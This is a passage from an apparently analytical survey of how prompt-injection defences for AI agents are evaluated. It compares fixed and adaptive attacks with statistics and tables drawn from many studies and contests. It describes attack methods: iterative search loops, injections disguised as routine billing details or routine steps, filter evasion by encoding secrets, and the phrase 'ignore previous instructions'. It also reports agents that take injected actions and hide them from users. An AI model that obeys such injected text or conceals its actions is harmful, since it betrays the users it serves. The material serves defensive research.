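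*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) proves that the guarantee fails once the inputs depend on earlier answers. An attacker who queries the sketch repeatedly can find a distribution of inputs on which it is wrong with constant probability. The attack's running time is polynomial in the size of the sketch. This holds even when the sketch is almost as long as the original list and has unlimited computing time.

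The designers of a sketch can partly protect it by keeping many independent copies and answering each query with a fresh one. This lets them handle roughly as many adaptive queries as they have copies, according to *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026). Techniques from adaptive data analysis, which limit what each answer reveals, raise that number to roughly the square of the number of copies. For several kinds of sketch, researchers have found attacks that succeed with a quadratic number of queries, so there is little room for further improvement.

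These theorems show that a guarantee can hold for every input chosen in advance and still fail once an attacker has seen a modest number of informative answers. They are about linear sketches, not language models, so they don't predict how many queries an injection takes. A commercial assistant normally answers every query with the same weights, so it has no fresh copies to switch to.

### What a search costs

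If D produces a working text once in a million draws, an attacker who draws from D at random needs a million tries on average, and about three million for a 95% chance of success. Suppose instead that she has a list of a million candidates, exactly one of which works, and she can tell from each reply which half of the remaining candidates contains the working one. She then needs only 20 replies, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

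Real feedback is much noisier than that. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a formula for how much the noise matters. If one of K candidates is correct, each reply carries I bits of information about which one, and the attacker accepts a chance ε of failing, she needs at least

[(1 − ε) log₂K − 1] / I

queries. With a million candidates and ε at 5%, that is about 18/I.

| What each reply reveals | Bits per reply | Minimum number of queries |
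|---|---|---|
| Which half of the candidates to keep | 1 | 18 |
| A noisy hint | 0.1 | 180 |
| A much fainter hint | 0.01 | 1,800 |
| Only whether one candidate worked | 0.0000214 | about 840,000 |

The last row is close to the number of attempts random sampling would need. Learning that one candidate failed rules out only that candidate, so an attacker who sees nothing but failures gains little from adapting. She gains more when a failed attempt also shows how close it came to working. For example, the assistant might mention that it noticed an odd instruction, or search for the salary file and then decline to send it. Working texts also tend to resemble each other, so she can try texts similar to a near miss. She can therefore find a working text easily even if it is very rare under D.

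Kaneko and Baldwin also state a simpler rule, that the attacker always needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries. This can't hold in general, because a reply that settled a yes-or-no question would carry one bit, and the attacker would then need only one query however small ε was. Their measurements of attacks on seven models are more useful. The attacks aimed to extract hidden system prompts, jailbreak the models, or recover text the models were supposed to have forgotten. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, those who also saw token probabilities about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning a few dozen. Attacks that revised each prompt after seeing the reply needed fewer queries in proportion to the information leaked, but repeated paraphrasing that ignored the replies showed no such pattern. None of the attacks was a prompt injection, and the experiments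 stopped at 2,000 queries, so they can't show how long harder searches would take.

A developer can make the search harder by revealing less. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system whose replies look like ordinary answers whether or not an injection survived, so an attacker who sees only the output has to infer whether it did. This helps less if she can buy the same assistant, set up her own inbox and watch which files it opens. Nasr and colleagues also distinguish a search that takes a lot of computation from one that is infeasible. Cryptographers rely on problems that would take more computation than current technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not meet that standard, and only increases the computation an attack needs.

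### Carrying a bound to a new distribution

A bound for D does imply something about D′ when the two are close. Cryptographers use two inequalities of this kind, which Bai, Lepoint and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography*, set side by side. In the notation used here, the first is

R(D′) ≤ M × R(D),

where M is the largest value of D′(x)/D(x), the factor by which any case has become more likely. The second is

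R(D′) ≤ R(D) + TV(D, D′),

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of |D(x) − D′(x)| over all cases. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same case.

Suppose the testers have bounded the rate at 0.3%. Suppose also that some kinds of injection become more common next month, but none by more than a factor of ten, and that the wording within each kind stays the same. Then M is at most 10, and the new rate is at most 3%. The total variation distance could be as high as 0.9, so the second inequality might only bound the new rate at 90.3%.

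The second inequality gives a tighter bound when a small part of the mail changes completely. If 2% of the injections come from a new sender with an unfamiliar text and the rest follow D, the distance is at most 0.02 and the overall rate is at most 2.3%. The first inequality gives no useful bound if D could never have produced the new text, because M is then infinite.

Suppose an attacker sends only one text, and D produces it once in a billion draws. M is then a billion, so the first inequality limits her success rate to 300 million percent. The distance is almost exactly 1, so the second limits it to just over 100%. Both limits are above 100%, so they rule nothing out. The first inequality already rules nothing out once M passes 333, and it can't be improved without further assumptions. For example, if the texts that always work make up 0.3% of D and the others never work, an attacker who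 draws only from the working texts makes each of them about 333 times as likely, and she always succeeds.

Bai and colleagues also use inequalities based on an average of the ratio instead of its maximum. One of them limits the new rate to the square root of R(D) × M₂, where M₂ is the average of D′(x)/D(x) over cases drawn from D′. With a rate of 0.3% under D and an average ratio of 10, the limit is 17%. This is weaker than the 3% limit for a maximum ratio of 10, but it still holds when a few cases have ratios far above 10.

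These tools work well in cryptography because the designer of a scheme knows both distributions, which are often bell curves with slightly different centres. With prompt injection, the attacker chooses D′ and the developer doesn't know what it is. As with the reweighted conformal thresholds described earlier, the developer can estimate M for a new mix of known attacks but not for attacks nobody has written yet.

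*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies an upper bound on the share of attacks that a judge model used as a guardrail will miss. The paper warns that the bound doesn't cover adaptive attackers, and that a change in the mix of attacks, in the users or in the judge model can invalidate it.

### A bound over all attacks at once

A natural fix is to bound the success rate of every attack the attacker could choose, so that the bounds cover whichever one she picks. Statisticians can do this with a union bound, which adds up the chances of being wrong about each attack.

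Suppose the attacker may append any 20 tokens to her email, and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are then 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible suffixes. Take any suffix that works on at least 1% of tasks. The chance that it fails on all of n independently drawn tasks is at most 0.99ⁿ. The chance that *any* such suffix fails on all n is therefore at most

10⁹⁴ × 0.99ⁿ,

which falls below 5% when n reaches about 22,000. So with 22,000 tasks, a tester can state with 95% confidence that every suffix with no success in the sample has a true success rate below 1%.

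The sample is small relative to the number of suffixes because the number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of suffixes. Each extra token of suffix length adds only about 1,080 tasks, so about 540,000 tasks would be enough even for an attacker who can write 500 tokens. The statement also holds for a suffix that the attacker chose after studying the sample, because it covers all suffixes at once.

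The statement covers only suffixes "with no success in the sample". To use it as a bound on the attacker, the tester must know that no suffix succeeded, and the direct way to check is to try all of them, about 10⁹⁴. At a billion suffixes a second, this would take more than 10⁷⁷ years, even if each suffix needed only one run instead of 22,000. If the tester tries a million suffixes and they all fail, the statement applies only to those million, and the attacker can use a different one.

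A tester might instead allow a different suffix for each task and try to bound the share of tasks that at least one suffix can break. If the model's output is deterministic, this needs even fewer tasks. If 299 independent tasks are all unbreakable, the tester can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of tasks are breakable. But showing that one task is unbreakable again means ruling out all 10⁹⁴ suffixes.

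In both calculations, the bound fails because the attacker searches, so a larger sample of tasks doesn't help. The tester would need a way to rule out huge numbers of suffixes without running them, which certificates try to provide for restricted classes of attack.

### Measuring an attack after finding it

Once someone has found an attack, a tester can measure its success rate with ordinary statistics. The tester searches for a suffix on one set of tasks, stops changing it, and then runs it on fresh tasks from the same source. Because the suffix is fixed before it meets the fresh tasks, the Clopper-Pearson interval from the section on held-out tests is valid however the search worked.

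Fresh tasks matter because the search favours suffixes that score well by luck. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 suffixes on 100 tasks, and each suffix has a true success rate of 2%. The best one will typically score 7% or 8% on those tasks, but about 2% on new ones.

*False Floors* (2026) follows this procedure, selecting attack templates on one set of runs and scoring them on another. An attacker limited to a single template for a whole pool of models succeeded 70% of the time. An attacker who knew which model it faced and could pick a template for each did about ten points better in a raw comparison. Both measurements are sound for the attackers tested, but a developer who had only the first would have learned little about the second attacker's success rate.

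The same approach works for an attacking program that writes a new text each time. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each target model, then has it write eight suffixes for each of 108 held-out examples, for a total of 864 attempts. Attempts on the same example are not independent, so a cautious upper bound for this attacker is based on the 108 examples rather than the 864 attempts. If every attempt had failed, that bound would be 2.7% instead of 0.35%.

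An upper bound on one attacker's success rate does not limit how well other attackers can do against the same defence. The measured rate is evidence that the best attack does at least this well. *Confidently Wrong* tested an attacker that chose among four paraphrases, and describes the resulting success rate as a lower bound on what is achievable, because a stronger optimiser or more queries would raise the rate.

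### The case for averaging over real attackers

The argument so far has assumed an attacker with the patience and skill to find the most effective injection. Most real attackers have limited time, see little feedback and copy what others have written. For a company estimating how many salary files it will lose next month, an average over the people who will actually send injections seems a better guide than the worst case.

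Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, supports this objection with an economic argument. The usual threat model assumes an attacker who keeps trying until something works, but two billion internet users can't each face one, because there are far fewer attackers than users. For attackers who want money, the expected gain from an attack, counting failures, must also exceed its cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) illustrates this with bank customers who use their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name may open an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield.

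Finding good victims is expensive too. Herley calculates that if one user in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must pay off, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among the rest. The attacker then has to turn access into money, and banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

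The average success rate directly affects how much an attacker can expect to earn. Suppose a stolen salary file is worth $20 to the sender and a typical injection works 0.3% of the time. Each email then earns six cents on average, so an attacker who spends ten minutes tailoring each one to its victim works at a loss.

Surveys of the web suggest that most injections are crude. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates. The most common template told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Website owners wrote many of the injections to keep AI systems away from their content or to detect such systems. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models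 that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

Google ran a similar search and found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few attempts to steal data. It saw no significant use of the advanced attacks that security researchers published in 2025.

Both searches began with known phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", so they would tend to miss carefully disguised injections and probably make the population look more repetitive than it is. Neither covered private email. Still, a company could draw a random sample of the injections it receives, measure how often they work, and use the result to predict next month's losses, if next month's attackers resemble this month's.

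### How the population of attackers changes

Small changes in the mix of inputs raise the bound only slightly. Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If the only change in a company's mail were that some kinds of injection became 32% more common, M would be at most 1.32, and a bound of 0.3% would rise to about 0.4%. The larger risk is that attackers start sending new kinds of injection, which they have several reasons to do.

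One factor is the attacker's payoff. Herley's argument depends partly on how hard it is to turn access into money, and he notes that the profit constraint disappears if an attack costs nothing or the prize is unlimited. Agents that can make payments remove several of the steps between access and money. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments, which are much harder to reverse than bank transfers. An assistant that gains permission to spend money can thus attract more capable attackers, even if it resists injections as well as before.

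The cost of an attack also depends on how many people use the same assistant. If a search costs $5,000 and finds a text that works 90% of the time, each email now earns $18 on average, and the search pays for itself after about 280 emails. Every later victim costs almost nothing. Herley calls such attacks scalable, but points out that an attack that reaches millions of people is easy to notice, so defenders can respond. The provider may block the text within days, which limits the total damage, but by then the attacker may have collected thousands of files.

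Better tools reduce the money and skill that the search requires. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) gives an attacking model a database of strategies and updates the database during the attack, so that what works on early tasks helps with later ones. Someone who buys or copies such a system doesn't need the skill of the person who built it. Writing about cyberattacks in general, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and said that cheap models and widely available hacking frameworks were reducing attackers' costs.

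Some people who write injections are not criminals, so a model of criminal profit won't predict what they do. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had been using the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures.

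The defence also changes who attacks and how. A filter that blocks all 54 common templates stops most of the measured senders, but the rest can write something else, and their success rate may be much higher than the old average. The company can't measure that rate in advance by replaying old injections, because the people who wrote them had never faced the filter. In tests on 1,024 web tasks, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that the original injections worked against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks, while an attacker who could revise them over up to 64 attempts succeeded on 65.23%.

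## Experiments that attack the same defence with fixed and with adaptive attacks

Fixed attacks misled researchers about how robust image classifiers were long before anyone built defences against prompt injection. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten detectors of doctored images, and in 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to break defences that had looked robust. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo*.

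Since 2025, several groups have made the same comparison for prompt injection, each testing a defence against a fixed text and then against an attacker who can react to the defence.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In the broadest of these comparisons, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to working, selects the most promising and updates its approach.

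They ran this loop in four ways. The first used GCG, the automated method described earlier that works from a model's weights. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks that scored well. The third was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks, making up to 800 attempts per case. A second model graded each attempt from 1 to 10 so that the search could build on near misses. Google's 2025 report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* had used a similar search. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

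Eight of the 12 defences were tested against the search on 80 cases from AgentDojo. One of them, Meta-SecAlign, is a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to ignore injections. The table shows results for the other seven when added to Meta-SecAlign and to two ordinary models. The first figure in each cell is the success rate of AgentDojo's Important Instructions template. The second is the share of cases in which the search found at least one injection that worked.

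| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
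| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four defences are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. On a fourth model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases without information about how MELON works, and in 95% with full information.

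A fixed test can make a defence look effective when the model itself resists the attack. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so the zeros for that model do not show whether any of the seven added defences helps. The search succeeded on GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases without a defence and in about half with Spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the other two columns, but the drop from 75% to 47% suggests that Spotlighting may help GPT-5 Mini somewhat. A single search run per case is noisy, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

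The remaining four defences were tested on other benchmarks. Attacks trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, and in 98% of cases against RPO, another jailbreak defence. They also succeeded in every case against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. Data Sentinel checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key. The trained attacker got past this check every time while still switching the target model to a different task.

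### An accurate interval for the wrong attack

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, tested their 70B model on all 949 AgentDojo cases. The Important Instructions template succeeded in 1.9% of them, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 1.13% to 2.98%. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 77 of its 80 cases (96%). If those 80 cases were an independent sample, the interval would run from about 89% to 99%.

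The two tests differ in more than the attack. The 949 cases include banking tasks, which Nasr and colleagues left out. Chen and colleagues also added sandwiching, although the search did slightly better against that combination, at 99%. The choice of cases can't explain the gap, because even if the search had failed on every AgentDojo case outside its 80, the 77 it broke would still be 8% of 949, well above the upper limit of 2.98%.

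*Meta-SecAlign* also compares fixed and adaptive attacks, using 208 tasks in which the attacker tried to make the model begin its answer with a particular word. Together, six fixed techniques succeeded on one task, a rate of 0.5% with an upper limit of 2.65%. GCG, an adaptive attack, succeeded on 47.1% of the same tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

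### What the human contest added

Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest collectively beat every challenge. Their results can be compared with the search's on 29 combinations of task, model and defence, of which the participants together broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each challenge, while the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

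On five of the six models, the success rate per submission was higher with the Prompt Guard detector than with no defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was 23.8% with Prompt Guard and 9.3% without. A detector that blocks suspicious text should not make attacks easier, so the two versions of the challenge probably attracted different people, or people who had learned different things by the time they tried. The average success rate over submissions therefore depends on who took part as much as on the defence.

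Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the automated search received the detectors' confidence scores. The sender of the newsletter would see neither when attacking a stranger's inbox. The attackers also had deliberately large budgets. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defences by these rates, because they tested each defence on its original benchmark where they could.

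The two figures in each cell of the table come from different attacks with different numbers of tries. The template had one try per case, and the search had up to 800. Some of the increase may come from trying many texts, whether or not the attacker learned anything from the failures.

### A cheaper attacker that sees only successes

Ma and colleagues built *AutoDojo* to test defences against an attacker with much less help. The attacker plants one text in a document that the agent will read, without knowing what the user will ask or which defence is running, and learns only how many user tasks the attack succeeded on. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the scores of earlier texts to suggest why they worked or failed, then writes a new one. It does this six times, starting from texts produced by existing attacks.

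They tested ten defences on 389 AgentDojo cases. These are the results for four of them with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defence | Fixed template | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Large numbers of retries can't explain the first row, because the attacker writes only six new texts per goal and the winning text has to work across different user requests. Ma and colleagues appear to have measured the final rates on the same tasks that guided the search, so lucky selection may have raised the rates a little, but not from zero to 28%. In the example they print, the winning text looks like ordinary billing details, so PIGuard, which removes sentences that resemble instructions, found nothing to remove.

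The effect was smaller on other models. AutoDojo raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and to 8.2% on the stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

More information did not always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues also gave the optimizer the reason each attempt had failed and PIGuard's internal scores, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The optimizer wrote texts aimed mainly at getting past the filter, and the agent was less likely to follow them. *Confidently Wrong* found the same weakness in paraphrases chosen to fool detectors. Doubling the number of rounds to 12 raised the rate only to 30.8%.

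An adaptive attack can also do worse than a fixed template. Against DataFilter, the best of four earlier adaptive methods succeeded in 5.7% of cases, less than half the template's 12.6%. With no defence, the template worked in about 59% of cases, AutoDojo in 52.4% and the best of the earlier methods in 23.1%. Ma and colleagues had given those earlier methods a smaller budget than their designers used, and most of the rates rose when two of the methods got their full training. AutoDojo must return a text that differs from all its starting texts, so it can't return the template even when the template works best. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so a tester should report the higher rate for each defence.

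Success also depended on what the user had asked for. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user spelled out the whole task, and in 54.2% where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from 24 cases built on only four user requests. Ma and colleagues found the same ordering with other filters and before any adaptation. This is plausible, because when an agent has been told to follow a to-do list, little distinguishes an injected item from the rest.

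### Learning or just trying again

Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, let a language model attack an agent for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the agent's earlier replies, while the agent starts afresh each round. They tested three attacking models against three defending models in 21 scenarios. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds.

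That looks like strong evidence that the attackers learned, but repetition alone could produce much of the increase. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 15 independent tries with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14%,

which is inside the reported range. If the first-round rate was nearer zero, or if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, repetition would explain less. To separate the two, a tester could give a second attacker 15 rounds without showing it any replies. The difference between the two attackers would be the effect of adapting.

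The experiment gives firmer evidence that results depend on which model attacks. Together, the three attacking models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. The defending models also had different weaknesses. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. The 60% figure is uncertain, with Jain and colleagues giving a 95% interval of 36% to 80%, but an average over all 21 scenarios would have hidden the weakness.

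### Defences that restrict actions

Some defences, such as Progent, limit what a model can do once an injection has misled it, rather than trying to prevent that. In Progent, a language model writes a list of permitted actions based on the user's request and may update it during the task. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the list. If the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the list should not allow the assistant to forward a salary file, however persuasive an injected instruction in one of the emails is.

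Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, retested Progent with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle. On three AgentDojo workplaces, the fixed template succeeded in 25.8% of cases on average without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack on Progent succeeded in 2.6% of cases.

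The adaptive attack on Progent was a single handwritten template with no search behind it, so the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% doesn't mean that adapting weakens attacks on Progent in general. The template presented the forbidden action as routine, to persuade the model that maintains the list to allow it. Narisetty and colleagues think this gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey.

The counts are small as well. Over three runs, the team-chat percentages correspond to 13 successes in 120 trials for the fixed template and 5 for the adaptive one. In banking, the adaptive template did better, with 8 successes in 216 trials against 4 for the fixed one. In the office workplace, no attack worked even without Progent, which lowers all three averages. The paper reports a standard deviation of only 0.04 percentage points for the 2.6%, but this measures how closely three runs on the same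 cases agreed, not how much the rate would change with another attack.

AutoDojo's search did better, succeeding against Progent in 7.7% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, but this was still far below its 28.0% against PIGuard. Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL and ROPE, two defences that track where information came from, resisted rewording, since rewriting an email doesn't change who sent it. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their search because the attack would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

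These results suggest that restricting actions makes adaptive attacks much harder, but the defences also stop agents from doing some legitimate work. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. On four of Ma and colleagues' five models, CaMeL impaired ordinary tasks more than any other defence tested. Nobody in these studies searched for an attack that achieves its goal using only permitted actions.

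### Training against optimised attacks

Meta-SecAlign was trained on simple, fixed injections. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a later project from some of the same researchers, trains a model on attacks optimised against that model. For each training example, an attacking model proposes eight injections, a judge scores them, and the process repeats 30 times. The defended model then learns from the best of those 240 injections. Comparable methods at AI companies, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, remain proprietary.

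SecPO also changes the training objective. The method behind Meta-SecAlign penalises the model for moving too far from its undefended version on injected text, which is where the undefended version behaves badly. SecPO instead compares the model's response to the injected text with the undefended model's response to the same text without the injection. The model can then change its behaviour under attack while keeping its ordinary skills.

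Running the full search against a large model takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues optimised the injections against Llama 3.1 8B and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B. The table compares three versions of the larger model on AgentDojo. The adaptive attack reproduces Nasr and colleagues' search, with 80 cases and up to 800 attempts on each.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed template | Adaptive search |
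|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign training | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign training cut the template's success rate by a factor of 12, but the search still succeeded in 63 of the 80 cases, compared with 65 for the undefended model. With SecPO, it succeeded in seven. Among the defences in these studies that don't restrict what the agent can do, this is the largest improvement against adaptive attacks. The model with SecPO completed 90.7% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, about the same as the undefended model's 89.7%.

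The fixed template had no successes against SecPO in 949 cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.32% if the cases are independent. That bound would still be misleading, because the search broke seven cases. Even if it had failed on the rest of the 949, its success rate would be 0.7%, which is above the bound. The 95% interval for the search's actual success rate runs from about 4% to 17%.

The gains carried over to attacks not used in training. On a benchmark of everyday instructions, two other search methods succeeded in 13.3% and 12.5% of cases, compared with over 90% after Meta-SecAlign training. Both methods resemble the training attack in using a language model to rewrite failed attempts. PISmith differs more, because it trains its attacker by reinforcement learning. Its success rate fell from 94.0% to 1.8%, but it had only ten attempts per case and its attacker had been trained on other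 tasks. Injections written on images also failed in tests with 1,600 attempts.

DTaP-Bench contains 1,838 fixed attacks on realistic agent tasks, and 140 of them (7.6%) still succeeded. Many of these presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of the 140, the agent also finished what the user had asked for, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful search from $5.92 to $34.90, though an attacker who reuses the resulting text can spread that cost over many victims. Chen and colleagues have published the model's weights, but their main tests cover only attackers who can't see them. They do report better resistance to GCG, which needs the weights. For the tests, they also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which many agents rely on.

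### Zero leaks in 15,000 attempts

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that an adaptive attacker never beat. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions, and an attacking model tried to extract them by direct injection, typing messages to the chatbot. In each round it sent ten messages, then used the five that had worked best to write the next ten.

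Each defence that relied on the chatbot to guard its own secrets eventually failed, and so did a filter on incoming messages. In this table, a major leak is a response that scored at least 0.9 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.3.

| Defence | Round of first major leak |
|---|---|
| Filtering incoming messages | 39 |
| Written security rules | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated order of priority | 247 |
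| Security rules before and after | 277 |
| Filtering the chatbot's output | None in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary software that blocks any response containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues tested it in six runs of 500 rounds, three with the filter alone and three with the other defences added, and saw no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 messages would make 30,000, so 15,000 is probably the number for each setup.

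The zero is less surprising given that the filter and the scoring program search for much the same thing. The scorer counts a leak when a response contains a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of its instructions. The filter would normally have blocked any such response already. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would miss a secret that the chatbot spelled out letter by letter or put in code. Such a theft would have scored zero. The search kept the messages with the highest scores, so it did not select for the kind of attack most likely to beat the filter.

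The 3/n rule assumes that past and future attempts share a single success rate. This attacker had no such rate, because each message depended on the results of earlier ones, so the rule can't show that at most 0.02% of attacks would succeed. If the number of messages is fixed in advance, 0.02% is still a valid 95% bound on the average chance that the messages *actually sent* would cause a leak the scorer could detect. It doesn't cover the next message, which the attacker would write after studying all the others.

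Against the defence that repeated its security rules before and after the user's message, a tester counting only major leaks would have seen 2,760 failed attacks in a row after 276 rounds and computed an upper bound of 0.11% on the success rate. The attacker got a major leak in the next round. This could have been luck, since a tiny constant chance of success would also produce a long run of failures followed by a single success. But the attacker was revising its messages, and the bound did not limit how effective the next revision could be.

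A bound on future attacks has to treat each complete campaign as one trial, because the campaigns started separately. Three campaigns without a leak give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the chance that another 500-round campaign by the same attacker would succeed. Pooling all six campaigns lowers the bound to 39%, but this assumes that the two setups are equally strong. Both bounds cover only leaks the scorer can detect, and only an attacker built on the same model with the same strategies. The 15,000 failures don't measure how often a different attack would work, such as asking the chatbot to encode its secrets first.

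## Attack success by attacker and number of attempts

Most of the experiments above tested each defence against one or two attackers. In public contests, hundreds of people attack the same models. AI companies also now publish enough results to compare human attackers with automated ones, and success rates after one attempt with those after many.

### What two contests counted

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in 2025 in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break the policies they were supposed to follow. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3.3%, succeeded. Zou and colleagues then built a benchmark from the contest's attacks, and the success rate rose to nearly 100% for every agent and policy they tested.

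That benchmark's list of attacks had beaten almost every agent, but the same list soon gave Anthropic almost no information about its newest ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company had stopped using the benchmark because several generations of Claude models had scored at or near the maximum.

In Gray Swan's later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest in full. Participants picked one of 41 scenarios and saw the conversation so far, including the exact action the attack had to cause. They then wrote text for one fixed place, such as the body of an email, and the agent had a single turn to respond. In one scenario, the text had to make an email assistant mark a message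 about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Of all attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these percentages depend on whether the organisers counted all attempts or only submissions. Participants could try a text and read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

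An attack counts as successful only if the agent also hides what it did, which lowers the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the check on its final reply. For Opus 4.5, 24% of the attempts with a harmful action passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of all attempts, four times its published rate.

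People found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

### Why the average is not an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability", because participants knew more about the agent's conversation than a real attacker usually would. That knowledge helps an attacker, but the average success rate still includes every weak attack the participants tried.

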